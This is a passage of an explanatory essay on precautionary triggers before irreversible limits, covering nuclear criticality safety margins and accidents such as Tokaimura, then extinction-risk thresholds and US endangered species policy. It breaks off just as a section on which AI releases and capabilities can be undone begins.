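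A reactor can run at a k of 1 because operators and control systems have time to correct small deviations within the narrow band below prompt critical. A process vessel has no control rods, and its operators often work within arm's reach of it. In 1978 a worker at the Siberian Chemical Combine put a fourth plutonium ingot into a container, exceeding the container's limit, then saw a flash and felt heat. The reaction stopped immediately, as the metal expanded and the ingot came out, but the worker's hands and arms had received more than 20 gray of radiation. (A dose of about 4 gray to the whole body kills roughly half of people who get no treatment.) Surgeons amputated both arms up to the elbows.

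Many accidents start more slowly or last longer. McLaughlin and colleagues report that about half of those in process plants had no sharp first burst. In a solution, heat and gas bubbles make the liquid less dense and stop the reaction, which may start again when the bubbles clear. Alarms and prompt evacuation have saved lives in such cases. They are a useful fallback for people across the room, but the person holding the vessel may already have received a fatal dose. In a fast excursion, no practical margin could leave enough time to respond.

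### Finding a critical mass without reaching it

Experimenters find out how much material is critical by placing a small neutron source in the assembly and counting neutrons as they add fuel. Each source neutron starts a short chain that dies out, and the chains get longer as k rises. The multiplication, M, is the count divided by the count with no fuel. In the simplest case M equals 1 / (1 − k), so its inverse, 1/M, falls to zero as k reaches 1.

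| Fuel in the assembly | M | 1/M |
|---|---|---|
| 0 kg | 1 | 1 |
| 10 kg | 2 | 0.5 |
| 15 kg | 4 | 0.25 |

Between 10 and 15 kg, 1/M fell by 0.05 per kilogram. At that rate the remaining 0.25 would take another 5 kg, so the critical mass should be 20 kg. A careful experimenter would add only part of that 5 kg, perhaps half, and then measure again. If 1/M at 17.5 kg turned out to be 0.10 instead of the expected 0.125, 1/M would be falling faster than it had seemed, and the new estimate would be about 19.2 kg.

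The method works because the assembly responds to every addition long before it becomes dangerous, and responds more strongly as it nears the limit. Modellers of the tropical ozone layer instead found almost no change for decades and then a collapse.

Measurement alone doesn't make the approach safe. Of the 60 accidents that McLaughlin and colleagues review, 38 happened in experiments or research reactors, where people approach criticality on purpose. At Los Alamos in August 1945, a physicist was stacking heavy bricks around a plutonium sphere to reflect neutrons back into it. The counters correctly showed that one more brick would take the assembly past critical, but he had left no margin for a slip of the hand. As he drew his hand back, the brick slipped and fell onto the assembly, and he died 28 days later.

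A protective action can itself cause an accident. In another Los Alamos experiment, in 1951, the emergency mechanism lifted one of two uranium cylinders out of a water tank so quickly that the moving water swung them closer together, which helped push the assembly past prompt critical. The crew were operating it remotely, so nobody was hurt. Hugh Paxton, a veteran of the laboratory, recalled that a distance of a quarter of a mile had made such bursts harmless to the operators.

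### The upper subcritical limit

A plant can't run an experiment for every tank and every possible spill, so its analysts calculate k by computer. They first test the program on experiments that really were critical. If it gives an average of 0.995 for systems whose true k is 1, it underestimates by 0.005, which is its bias. The bias is itself uncertain, because the experiments differ from one another and there are only so many of them. Analysts subtract both amounts from 1, then subtract an administrative margin for errors that nobody has identified:

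upper subcritical limit = 1 − bias − bias uncertainty − administrative margin

1 − 0.005 − 0.010 − 0.05 = 0.935

Despite its name, the upper subcritical limit works as a trigger, and the actual limit is a k of 1. If the calculated k exceeds 0.935 under normal or credible abnormal conditions, the plant has to change the design or the procedure before work starts.

The bias uncertainty corresponds to the measurement error in the fisheries margin. US regulators generally accept 95 percent confidence that the allowance covers 95 percent of comparable critical systems. With a very large number of experiments, analysts would multiply the spread of the results by 1.645. In standard statistical tables, the multiplier rises to about 2.1 for 50 experiments and 2.9 for ten, so a plant with little test data needs a wider margin even if the program is just as accurate.

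In this example the administrative margin is more than three times the other two deductions combined. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Notice of Availability of Interim Staff Guidance Documents For Fuel Cycle Facilities*, from June 2006, explains how US reviewers should judge this margin. They have generally accepted 0.05 at plants handling low-enriched uranium (at most about 10 percent uranium-235), provided the plant has checked its program properly. They should never accept less than 0.02, because the basic nuclear data are uncertain by 1 to 2 percent and programmers have occasionally found mistakes of about that size in the software.

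The Commission also tells reviewers to reject purely statistical arguments for a particular administrative margin. This seems right, since a statistical test can only measure the errors that show up in the data. But it means the margin rests on experience and judgement, and a wider margin reduces how much a plant can store and process. By 2006 companies were pressing for smaller margins.

In 2025 Oak Ridge National Laboratory updated the methods in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Determination of Bias and Bias Uncertainty for Criticality Safety Computational Methods*. Its formula makes a further deduction for known gaps in the testing, such as a material that appears in the plant but in none of the experiments. It also treats the two directions of bias differently, generally giving analysts no credit when a program tends to overestimate k, because they might have overestimated the bias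 itself. The table applies these rules to four invented cases.

| Case | Bias | Uncertainty | Known gap | Administrative margin | Upper subcritical limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary low-enriched process | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.935 |
| Near-identical experiments | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.965 |
| One untested material | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.05 | 0.925 |
| Program overestimates k | 0 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.940 |

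### Margins for untested conditions

Reviewers judge whether a margin of 0.05 is too large or too small mainly by how closely the plant resembles systems that experimenters have already tested. The 2006 guidance lists several considerations.

| Consideration | Supports a smaller margin | Supports a larger margin |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Nearly the same shapes, materials and neutron energies | Few similar experiments of good quality |
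| Model of the plant | Dependably pessimistic throughout the plant's life | Less cautious than normal industry practice |
| Check of the program | Well beyond industry guidelines | Confidence below 95 percent, or trends ignored |
| Sensitivity | Errors in the data hardly change k | Errors in the data change k a great deal |
| Other evidence | Handbooks or experience confirm the result | Independent evidence casts doubt on it |

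A plant may also justify a smaller margin for abnormal conditions alone, since those conditions are already unlikely. The guidance gives no general figure for highly enriched uranium or plutonium. In those systems, k usually responds more strongly to any change, and regulators have required larger margins for highly enriched uranium.

A margin is easy to set for finished reactor fuel standing in water, because experimenters have tested assemblies with almost the same pellets, spacing and enrichment, and strict quality checks keep the product from varying. A tank of solution can change in concentration, volume and even shape, so a good match with one experiment is less useful for predicting how it will behave after it changes.

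Analysts can measure the similarity between the plant and the experiment by calculating how far errors in the nuclear data would affect both in the same way. The result is a correlation, where 1 is a perfect match. The 2006 guidance treats 0.95 or more as very high similarity and 0.90 to 0.95 as high, but warns reviewers not to rely on the software alone.

The 2025 report shows how large the error can be without a close match, using the example of a solution of highly enriched uranium in heavy water, which absorbs fewer neutrons than ordinary water. The solution's average neutron energy lies between those of two well-tested groups, ordinary solutions and solid metal. Interpolating between the groups predicts a bias of −0.002, but the true bias is −0.0125. The difference of more than 0.01 is about a fifth of a 0.05 margin and half of the 0.02 minimum. An analyst who checked only that the solution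 fell within the tested range would have missed this error.

Adding experiments of the wrong kind doesn't help. In the same example, the average bias for the solutions alone is −0.0038, but it shrinks to −0.0013 when analysts add the metal experiments, because the program's error has the opposite sign for metal. A hundred experiments that use the same batch of fuel also provide less information than a hundred independent ones, since any mistake in describing the fuel affects all of them.

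When analysts have to go beyond the tested range, existing guidance suggests extending a trend by no more than 10 percent and bridging gaps of no more than 20 percent. If a plant relies on an untested material to absorb neutrons, analysts can leave it out of the model and see whether k is still low enough. They can also assume a larger error than the data suggest. The data for boron, a strong absorber, are uncertain by at most 2 percent, so analysts might assume 10 percent less boron and deduct the resulting change in k. The report acknowledges that this factor of five is arbitrary and says it was chosen because it is easy to defend.

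### The double contingency principle

A low k doesn't always mean a system is safe. The 2006 guidance gives the example of a vessel of dry uranium oxide powder, which may be far below critical but become critical if water is added. Natural uranium in ordinary water, by contrast, can have a k close to 1 and never exceed it. In the 1/M example, where k rises by 0.05 per kilogram, a k of 0.935 corresponds to 18.7 kg. That leaves 1.3 kg before the material goes critical, which may be ample for errors in the calculation but is much too little if a worker adds a 2 kg batch twice.

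Plants deal with such mistakes through the double contingency principle. Under the US rule for spent fuel, as reproduced on the legal website FindLaw, no single mishap may be enough to cause a criticality accident. It must take two or more improbable changes that don't depend on each other, whether they happen together or one after the other. For example, a plant might limit the mass in each batch and also use vessels so narrow that a double batch would still be below critical.

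Suppose each of the two protections has a one in a thousand chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent and staff repair any fault within the year, both should fail in the same year about once in a million years. If one in ten failures of the first protection also disables the second, this rises to once in 10,000 years. Even when failures are independent, late detection raises the risk. If nobody checks the first protection for ten years, there is about a 1 percent chance that it has already failed, and the yearly risk of an accident rises to about one in 100,000.

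At a fuel plant in Novosibirsk, Russia, two protections against criticality failed slowly, leaving the calculated margin wrong for years before an accident in May 1997. The plant collected waste from etching fuel rods in two flat tanks, designed to be thin enough that criticality would take more than 100 kg of uranium-235. Over the years the walls bulged, increasing the tanks' thickness from 100 mm to as much as 132 mm in places, and an unmonitored crust of uranium built up inside. The plant had also switched from 36 percent to 90 percent enriched uranium without consulting the nuclear regulator about the tanks. The tanks went critical with about 17 kg of uranium-235, and did so five more times over the next 26 hours. Nobody received a significant dose.

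### Sixty accidents and their causes

McLaughlin and colleagues' count of 60 accidents excludes those at large power reactors. The 22 in process plants killed nine people, and three survivors lost limbs. Twenty-one of the 22 involved solutions or slurries, and the other was the 1978 accident with metal ingots. None involved dry powder, and none happened in storage or transport.

Liquids are dangerous partly because mixing uranium or plutonium with water greatly reduces the amount needed for criticality. *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020), an American Nuclear Society paper by the NCSD Education Committee, points out that liquids also leak, flow and collect in unintended places. A solution that is safe in a narrow pipe can go critical in a wide tank.

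Every process accident had more than one cause. The dominant cause each time was human, and none was due solely to broken equipment. McLaughlin and colleagues also find some responsibility among supervisors, senior managers and regulators. None of the accidents resulted from a faulty calculation by a criticality analyst, so a larger administrative margin, which covers errors in calculating k, would probably have prevented few of them.

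The first of them, at the Mayak plant in the Soviet Union in March 1953, is typical. The plant limited each vessel to 500 grams of plutonium, but workers planned to combine 624 grams in a vessel that the log listed as empty. The vessel already held 224 grams, and the total of about 850 grams was enough to start a reaction.

In another case, a supervisor tried to bring a process back within its limits before management found out, and the improvised work led to a death. A trigger is of little use if the first people to notice a problem have a reason to hide it. McLaughlin and colleagues recommend that companies and regulators encourage staff to report such problems, even if this means punishing fewer people.

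### Tokaimura, 1999

JCO, a Japanese fuel company, filled occasional special orders in a small building in Tokaimura. In September 1999 three workers there were preparing 16.8 kg of uranium, enriched to 18.8 percent, as a solution for an experimental reactor. The limit for uranium of this kind was 2.4 kg per batch, so the order required seven batches.

JCO's licence required workers to dissolve each batch in a dedicated vessel and store the solution in tall, narrow columns. The company had already switched to dissolving the batches in open steel buckets, which saved about an hour. The workers then made a more serious change by replacing the columns with a precipitation tank that was 45 cm wide and held about 100 litres. The tank had a stirrer and was easier to empty. The drain below the columns was only about 10 cm above the floor, which made it awkward to fill the product bottles.

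They poured in four batches on 29 September and two more the next morning. The radiation alarms sounded at about 10:35, while one man was pouring the seventh batch and another was holding the funnel. Investigators later found 183 grams of uranium still in the flask, so the tank held about 16.6 kg, nearly seven times the batch limit, in 45 litres of solution. The same solution would have been far below critical in the columns.

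The first burst probably produced only 2 to 3 percent of the accident's total energy, but it gave the two men at the tank fatal doses. Their estimated doses were 16 to 20 and 6 to 10 gray-equivalents, a unit that adjusts for the type of radiation. One died after 82 days and the other after 210. The third worker, at a desk a few metres away, received between 1 and 4.5 gray-equivalents and left hospital after almost three months.

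The reaction continued for about 20 hours. JCO's licence stated that a criticality accident was not credible, so the company had made no plans for one, and other nuclear sites had to supply experts and neutron detectors. A jacket of cooling water around the tank was reflecting neutrons back into the solution. Teams of three took turns working on the pipes outside the building, and each person had to stop before receiving 0.1 sievert. Draining part of the water cut the power to about a quarter. Blowing out the rest with argon stopped the reaction, and workers then added boric acid through a hose to keep it from restarting.

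Tokaimura's mayor advised people living within 350 metres to leave, and the prefecture advised everyone within 10 km to stay indoors. About 90 percent of the roughly 200 evacuees received less than 5 millisieverts, and none received more than 25.

The batch limit had a very wide margin, since one batch in the wide tank was only about a seventh of the amount that went critical. But the limit protected the workers only as long as they kept the batches apart or used vessels of the right shape, and their decision to use the tank removed both protections. The plant nominally had two barriers, but both depended on the same people following the same procedure, and those people apparently had little idea why it mattered.

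### How the field learned from its accidents

The deaths were irreversible, but each accident was small. None of the process accidents damaged equipment, and only Tokaimura gave members of the public a measurable dose. Investigators could usually question survivors, analyse the solution and work out what had happened, and other plants changed their practices.

In the late 1950s and early 1960s there was about one process accident a year in both the United States and Russia. From the mid-1960s the rate fell to roughly one a decade. Companies hired criticality specialists, and experts published standards on critical masses and good practice. In Russia nearly all process vessels had unsafe shapes before the first accident, and by 1968 plants had replaced more than 95 percent of them. Lower production after the peak years of the Cold War may explain some of the decline, but the new vessels directly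 addressed the most common cause of accidents. According to the NCSD Education Committee, the last reported accident as of October 2020 was in 1999.

The narrow vessel is probably the field's best safety measure, because it works even when nobody notices a mistake. Engineers learned its value from accidents with wide vessels. They could improve their margins this way only because no accident's effects spread far beyond the plant fence.

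Even so, some operators were slow to learn from earlier accidents. JCO's workers poured solution into a wide tank more than 40 years after the accident at Mayak, and the officials who approved the company's licence had accepted its claim that a criticality accident could not happen.

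## Species extinction: acting before an unknown point of no return

Conservationists have to set triggers that act before a species reaches its point of no return, which they can only guess at. Nobody can find that point the way physicists find a critical mass, by adding fuel in small steps and stopping short of it. Moving a species closer to the point does harm in itself, and a population that crosses it may never recover.

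### Why the limit comes before the last death

When the last male northern white rhino died in 2018, two females were still alive, but they could no longer breed without a laboratory. A species' limit is the population size below which it will probably die out despite any help people can realistically give. This limit is usually well above a few animals.

Small populations are at risk partly because scattered animals struggle to find mates, which is the Allee effect that worried the fisheries scientists at ICES. Inbreeding adds to the risk. In a simple model, a population of N breeding animals loses 1/(2N) of its genetic variation in each generation. A population of fifty loses 1 percent per generation, while a population of ten loses 5 percent, or about 40 percent over ten generations. The effects of harmful genes then show up more often, and the animals have fewer healthy young.

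Chance also matters more as numbers fall. If a population produces only five young, the odds that all are the same sex are 1 in 16. With 20 young, they are about 1 in 500,000. The last few dusky seaside sparrows, a Florida subspecies, were all male. Larger accidents can ruin populations that look safe. The heath hen, a grouse on the island of Martha's Vineyard, grew from fewer than 100 birds to almost 2,000 after Massachusetts gave it a reserve in 1908. A fire in 1916, a hard winter, hawks and disease then reduced the population to about a dozen birds by 1927, nearly all of them male. The last one disappeared in 1932.

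A species may also be past the point of no return while many adults are still alive, such as a long-lived tree whose seedlings no longer survive. Ecologists call these delayed losses extinction debt. A common rule of thumb is that the share of species a region can keep equals the share of habitat left, raised to the power of about 0.25. Clearing 90 percent of a forest would then eventually eliminate about 44 percent of the species that live only there, though many would persist for decades. Most of the harm comes after the cause, as with CFCs, and a count of living animals gives little warning of it.

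### Quasi-extinction thresholds

Because they can't locate the limit, analysts choose a higher stand-in level, called a quasi-extinction threshold, and estimate the chance that the population will fall to it. The simplest model assumes that the population grows at an average yearly rate μ, with random swings of typical size σ. If μ is above zero:

chance of ever falling to the threshold = (threshold / current population)^(2μ/σ²)

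In the model, a population whose average growth is zero or negative eventually reaches the threshold. The table applies the formula to a population of 1,000 animals that grows by an average of 1 percent a year.

| Threshold | Chance with yearly swings of 10% | Chance with yearly swings of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 animal | 0.0001% | 3% |
| 50 animals | 0.25% | 22% |
| 250 animals | 6% | 50% |

The estimated extinction risk for the same population can range from almost zero to about 50%, depending on the threshold and how much the population's size varies. A published risk therefore means little unless the reader knows the threshold. Estimates that use a threshold of one animal are the least reliable, because the formula leaves out inbreeding and the difficulty of finding mates.

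Linden and Runge (2025), in *Update to a management-focused population viability analysis for North Atlantic right whales*, set their threshold at 50 proven females (females that have had a calf). They estimate a 23.4 percent chance that the number will fall below 50 within 100 years if measures in the United States and Canada continue to reduce deaths. By the cost rule, a risk that high justifies further protection if a miss would be more than about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm. The latest official estimate is about 70 living proven females, which leaves a margin of about 20.

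### The Red List criteria

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) publishes the Red List, the best-known ranking of extinction risk. A species counts as critically endangered, the last category before extinction in the wild, if it meets any one of five criteria.

| Criterion | Threshold for critically endangered |
|---|---|
| A. Rapid decline | A fall of at least 80% over ten years or three generations, whichever is longer; 90% if the cause is reversible, understood and no longer operating |
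| B. Small range | A range under 100 km² or an occupied area under 10 km², plus signs of trouble such as continuing decline |
| C. Small and declining population | Fewer than 250 mature individuals, plus a continuing decline (25% in three years or one generation, for instance) |
| D. Very small population | Fewer than 50 mature individuals |
| E. Extinction probability | At least a 50% chance of extinction in the wild within ten years or three generations, whichever is longer, up to 100 years |

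Criterion A's threshold depends partly on whether the cause of a decline is reversible. A species qualifies after losing 90 percent of its numbers if the cause is known, stopped and reversible, but after losing 80 percent if any of these conditions is not met.

Criterion E comes closest to the probabilities in the cost rule. A 50 percent chance of extinction over ten years is about 6.7 percent a year. The next category down, endangered, requires a 20 percent chance within 20 years or five generations, which is about 1.1 percent a year over 20 years. The threshold for vulnerable species is 10 percent within 100 years, or about 0.1 percent a year. Assessors seldom use criterion E because few species have enough data for a credible model.

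The Red List describes extinction risk but does not oblige anyone to act. A government that waited for a 50 percent chance of extinction before acting would be treating the loss of a species as no worse than an unnecessary conservation programme.

### The cap on human-caused deaths of marine mammals

US law has a rule that does call for action. The Marine Mammal Protection Act sets a yearly cap, called potential biological removal or PBR, on the number of animals that people may kill in each population, mostly by accident in fishing gear. If deaths exceed it, the population becomes "strategic", and the government generally has to draw up a plan to reduce deaths in the fisheries responsible. The formula is:

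PBR = minimum population estimate × half the maximum growth rate × recovery factor

The recovery factor can be as high as 1.0 for a healthy population and is normally 0.1 for an endangered one. The latest assessment of the North Atlantic right whale, NOAA Fisheries' *North Atlantic Right Whale (Eubalaena glacialis)* (2024), puts the minimum population at 367 and assumes a maximum growth rate of 4 percent a year:

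367 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.73 whales a year

That allows about three deaths every four years. With a factor of 0.5, the cap would be 3.67. The table shows how the factor changes the cap and the population's doubling time if it otherwise grew at the full 4 percent.

| Recovery factor | Deaths allowed a year | Years to double | Detected toll (5.45 a year) ÷ cap | Estimated deaths (14.8 a year) ÷ cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
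| 0.1 | 0.73 | 19 | 7.4 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 3.67 | 23 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 1.0 | 7.34 | 35 | 0.7 | 2 |

With no human-caused deaths, doubling would take about 18 years. A factor of 0.1 delays recovery by only about a year, while a factor of 1.0 almost doubles the wait. A long delay matters little for a large population but is dangerous for one of a few hundred, because every extra year at that size is another chance for an accident like the heath hen's fire.

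The minimum population is the lower end of a 60 percent interval around the best estimate of 372 whales. This corresponds to a z of about 0.84, which the cost rule gives when a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm. The statistical part of the rule is therefore less cautious than the 95 percent standard ICES uses for fish, and it lowers the estimate by only five whales. Nearly all the caution comes from the recovery factor, which, like the administrative margin in a nuclear plant, rests on judgement about errors that the statistics don't capture. In simulations of the rule, a factor of 0.5 was enough to absorb plausible biases in the data. Reducing it further to 0.1 lets the population recover faster.

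The last two columns of the table show how much depends on the way deaths are counted. People found an average of 5.45 dead or seriously injured right whales a year in 2018–2022, but a model based on photographs of individual whales gives an estimate of 14.8 deaths a year. NOAA Fisheries attributes all the estimated deaths to people, because human activity killed all 33 adults and juveniles for which examiners could determine a cause of death. Whales that die slowly in fishing gear lose fat and may sink before anyone finds them. With a factor of 1.0, an agency that counted only the whales people found would have concluded that deaths and serious injuries were within the cap.

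The cap has made the problem visible but has done much less to solve it. The population fell 26 percent, from 483 in 2011 to 358 in 2020, despite decades of federal protection. Studies found that gear rules introduced before 2010 had not reduced deaths from entanglement. In 2022 Congress postponed new gear rules for the lobster fishery until the end of 2028, and in January 2025 the government withdrew a proposal to slow down more ships. Survival has improved since 2020. *Population size estimation of North Atlantic right whales from 1990-2024* puts the population at 384 at the start of 2024, which would raise the cap only to about 0.76. The Associated Press' *Rare North Atlantic right whale population drops* (2026) reports the newest figure, from November, of 382, a small fall after several years of slow growth.

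### A margin for slow detection

A single default recovery factor of 0.1 treats all endangered species alike, although some are far closer to extinction than others. In *Suggested Guidelines for Recovery Factors for Endangered Marine Mammals*, Taylor, Scott and colleagues (2003) proposed a graded scale. They first had to guess the population size below which small numbers become a danger in themselves. Hawaiian monk seals seemed to have run into small-population problems even before they declined to 1,400 animals, and earlier work on sea otters had suggested a safe minimum of 1,850. Taylor and colleagues chose 1,500, but acknowledged that the dangers for most endangered species are unknown and sometimes unknowable. If 1,500 is roughly right, a species that becomes critically endangered on the Red List by falling below 250 mature animals is already far below that limit.

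They then asked how large a population must be for scientists to notice that it is declining before it falls to 1,500. They assumed a decline of 10 percent a year, similar to that of the western Steller sea lion, which lost more than half its numbers before most people realised. Surveys take place every four years. Precision is the typical survey error as a share of the population.

| Survey error | Years to detect the decline, 1-in-4 error rates | Starting population needed | Years to detect, 1-in-20 error rates | Starting population needed |
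|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 3,338 | 12 | 4,980 |
| 50% | 12 | 4,980 | 32 | 36,799 |
| 80% | 16 | 7,429 | 44 | 122,176 |

Each error rate applies to both false alarms and misses. If scientists insist on the usual 1-in-20 standard with moderately imprecise surveys, the starting population must be almost 37,000 animals instead of about 5,000. Demanding stronger proof has the same effect as moving the trigger closer to the limit.

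Taylor and colleagues therefore accept the weaker standard as proof of a decline but require the stronger one as proof of an increase. Under their scale, an endangered population with a proven decline gets a factor of 0.1 whatever its size, and so does any population below 1,500. One above about 5,000, well surveyed and definitely growing, gets 0.5. For the humpback whales of the central North Pacific, with at least 3,698 animals and a rising trend, the factor would rise from 0.1 to 0.3, tripling the cap.

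The calculation covers only the time to detect a decline. After 12 years, the population is already down to 1,500, and it continues to shrink until somebody protects it.

### How late protection comes

Under the US Endangered Species Act of 1973, most protections begin only when the government adds a species to an official list. A 1993 study by David Wilcove and colleagues found that species were added very late. For those listed between 1985 and 1991, the median population at listing was 1,075 for vertebrates, 999 for invertebrates and fewer than 120 for plants.

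Eberhard, Wilcove and Dobson (2022), in *Too few, too late*, repeated the exercise for species listed from 1992 to 2020 and found no significant change. They used the top of the range wherever the government gave one, so the true numbers are, if anything, lower. Six species had no known survivors in the wild when they were listed. Eberhard and colleagues suspect that most of the others had become rare long before they were listed, and that the agency was working through an old backlog more than it was missing new declines.

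The law allows about two years between a petition to protect a species and a final decision. The median wait was 5.9 years for species petitioned in 1992–1999, 9.1 years in 2000–2009 and 3.0 years in 2010–2020. The last figure probably understates the wait, since it leaves out species that were still waiting in 2020. Waits were longest in 2000–2009, which also had the most petitions, with 203 compared with 49 in the earlier period and 26 in the later one. Funding per listed species has fallen by almost half since 1985.

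In Taylor and colleagues' example, a population numbers 1,500 when scientists detect a 10 percent annual decline. It would shrink to about 1,110 during a three-year wait, or to about 600 during a nine-year wait. For 1,500 to remain after nine years, the population would have had to start at about 12,400 instead of 5,000.

Despite these delays, very few listed species have died out. *Extinction and the U.S. Endangered Species Act* counts four confirmed extinctions after listing and 22 possible ones, so at least 98 percent of listed species have survived so far. It estimates that the law has prevented 291 extinctions. But another 71 listed species that are extinct or possibly extinct were last seen before they were listed. These were failures too, but the survival rate excludes them because it counts only extinctions after listing.

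Species can also survive for decades without recovering. By 2021, 48 years after the Endangered Species Act passed, only 54 US species had recovered enough to leave the list. Others may still die out because of past damage to their habitat, a delayed effect called extinction debt. In *How many species in the United States warrant consideration*, Greenwald, Kemppinen and colleagues (2026) count 1,682 protected species and 2,204 more that may need protection. They work for the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group that regularly petitions for listings, so their count of candidates is probably generous.

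### The pipistrelle and the condor

The Christmas Island pipistrelle was a small bat found only on an Australian island in the Indian Ocean. Researchers had recorded its decline since the 1990s without establishing the cause. By early 2009 perhaps 20 were left, and bat specialists had been pressing for a captive colony. The government asked an expert group for advice and approved a capture attempt in July. The team that arrived in August could find only one bat and failed to catch it. The bat's last recorded call was on 26 August 2009.

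The California condor had been almost as close to extinction, with 22 birds in 1982. The US government had started a captive flock but planned to leave some condors in the wild. Then six of the 15 wild birds disappeared in the winter of 1984–85, and officials decided to catch the rest. The National Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, sued to stop them, partly because it feared that the condors' habitat would lose its protection once no condors lived there. An appeals court sided with the government, and biologists trapped the last wild condor in April 1987, bringing all 27 living condors into captivity. Releases began in 1992, and there are now more than 500 birds, most of them in the wild.

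The two rescues began with similar numbers, so population size doesn't explain the different results. Condors can live for decades and are easy to see, and zoos had already bred a related species from the Andes. The pipistrelles were short-lived and hard to catch, and nobody had bred them. With twenty animals left, rescuers had several years to save the condors but only a few months to save the pipistrelles, so a trigger for a short-lived species has to come much earlier.

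Waiting for certainty about the cause was a mistake in the pipistrelle's case, because a captive colony protects a species from a threat nobody has identified. But capture also has risks. A wild condor chick died in 1980 while biologists were measuring it. Keepers who treated condors for parasites also seem to have wiped out a louse that lived only on those birds. The condor's recovery is still incomplete, because lead from hunters' ammunition continues to poison the birds and the wild flock depends on releases from captivity.

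### Backups

If a species dies out in the wild, a captive colony may allow people to repair a loss that would otherwise be irreversible. Suppose a wild population has a 20 percent chance of dying out over 50 years and a captive one has a 10 percent chance of failing. If the two risks are independent, the chance of losing both is 2 percent. The chance is higher if one disease could reach both populations, or if the captive colony depends on restocking from the wild.

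Making a backup removes the smallest share of a species while the species is still common. Ten unrelated animals carry about 95 percent of the genetic variation in a large population, and 20 carry 97.5 percent. Taking 20 from a population of 1,000 removes 2 percent of it, but taking 20 pipistrelles in 2009 would have meant taking all of them. The trigger for making a backup should therefore come well before the trigger for emergency rescue.

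*Evolving conservation*, a 2026 paper, says that moving animals into captivity is normally a last resort in the US, and recommends storing reproductive cells and tissue from wild animals whenever the opportunity arises. Frozen cells have already helped the black-footed ferret, a species whose living members nearly all descend from seven animals. In 2020, scientists cloned a ferret from cells frozen in 1988 that came from an animal outside those seven lines. Frozen cells preserve genes but not habitat or learned behaviour, and a release can succeed only after someone removes the original threat.

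### The safe minimum standard

The cost rule requires an estimate of how bad a miss would be, and nobody has one for an obscure species. In 1952 the economist Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed the safe minimum standard to get around this problem. Under this standard, society should keep enough of each species and its habitat to avoid irreversible loss, without first proving that the species is valuable. In 1978 another economist, Richard Bishop, stated the exception that now usually accompanies the standard, which is that society need not meet it if the social cost is unacceptably large.

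Under the cost rule, conservationists must show that the expected loss exceeds the cost of protection. The standard instead makes protection the default and requires developers to show that it costs too much. That cost is easier to estimate than the value of an unstudied fish. But the standard sets no number for an "unacceptably large" cost, so the decision depends on who judges it.

Bishop first defended the standard as a way of avoiding the worst outcome, but whether that argument works depends on what people are unsure about. Suppose a plant costs 5 to preserve and a disease would cost 100. If the plant is known to contain a cure but the disease may not strike, the worst loss is 100 without the plant and 5 with it, so preservation is better. If the disease is certain but the plant may not contain a cure, the worst loss is 100 without the plant and 105 with it. Minimizing the worst loss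 would then mean letting the plant die out to save 5. Richard Ready and Bishop pointed out this reversal in 1991. Option value and a duty to later generations are better arguments for the standard than avoiding the worst case.

### TVA v. Hill and the exemption committee

The Endangered Species Act originally had no such cost exception for federal projects. It requires federal agencies to ensure that their actions are not likely to jeopardise a listed species. In 1973 a biologist discovered the snail darter, a small fish, in a Tennessee river where the federal Tennessee Valley Authority was building the Tellico Dam. In *TVA v. Hill* (1978) the Supreme Court stopped the nearly finished dam, holding that Congress had meant to "halt and reverse the trend toward species extinction, whatever the cost."

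Congress responded within months by creating the Endangered Species Committee, nicknamed the "God Squad", which can exempt a project even if it may wipe out a species. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026), the committee must find that the project has no reasonable alternative, that its benefits outweigh those of other courses of action, and that it matters regionally or nationally. The applicant must also have followed the process in good faith.

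In its first decisions, in January 1979, the committee approved a dam in Wyoming but refused to exempt Tellico, solely on economic grounds. Tellico was about 95 percent complete, but one member, the economist Charles Schultze, observed that its benefits would not cover even the cost of finishing it. Congress then exempted the dam in a spending bill. The darter survived because biologists had moved some to other rivers and later found more elsewhere, and it came off the list in 2022. In 2025 researchers concluded that it had never been a separate species. If they are right, this well-known trigger was partly a false alarm.

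The committee granted another exemption in 1992, for logging in northern spotted owl habitat, and then did not meet for more than 30 years. In January 2025 President Trump ordered it to convene at least quarterly, but it made no decisions that year. On 31 March 2026 it voted unanimously to exempt oil and gas activities in the Gulf of Mexico, only its third exemption, as Greene (2026) reported.

This exemption relied on a provision nobody had used before. Under the law, the committee "shall" grant an exemption if the defence secretary finds that national security requires it. Pete Hegseth made that finding, arguing that environmental lawsuits threatened energy supplies during the war with Iran, according to *Panel last convened during Timber Wars exempts Gulf oil drilling* (Brown, 2026). The law is unclear on whether the committee must still apply its usual tests after such a finding.

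The species most at risk is Rice's whale, which lives only in the Gulf. The government's last estimate was 51 animals. In 2025, government scientists found that drilling without precautions could jeopardise the whale's survival, and they required measures to keep ships from hitting it. Oil companies had been complying with such measures while continuing to produce. The exemption removes the requirement for existing leases and for new ones issued through 2029, some of which could last 40 years.

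The whales may survive despite the exemption. Some older safeguards remain in force, companies may continue to take care, and the Marine Mammal Protection Act still applies. But even if all 51 whales counted as the minimum population, that law's formula would allow only about one death every ten years. If a court had halted drilling unnecessarily, the mistake would have been easier to correct than extinction. Congress or a higher court could have restarted drilling, though with real losses in the meantime, whereas there is no captive colony of Rice's whales from which to restore the species.

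Several groups have sued over the exemption. Because of it, a federal judge in June 2026 dismissed as moot an older challenge to the 2025 scientific analysis, according to *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis* (Farah, 2026). In July, National Geographic's *What proposed changes to the Endangered Species Act mean for wildlife* (2026) described four proposed rule changes that would let officials consider economic effects more easily when deciding whether and how to protect a species. Economic effects would then influence whether a species is protected at all, as well as who is later exempted from the protections.

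## Which AI releases, leaks and capabilities can be undone

Breeders brought back the California condor by multiplying the survivors in a small captive flock. People can also make more copies of a dangerous AI model from just one, so anyone who wants the model gone has to delete every copy.

Developers can reverse most of the steps they take with a model before outsiders hold a copy. The table lists six situations, roughly from easiest to hardest to undo.

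| Situation | What people can stop | How fast | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | The run | Seconds after a decision | Saved weights, which the developer can delete |
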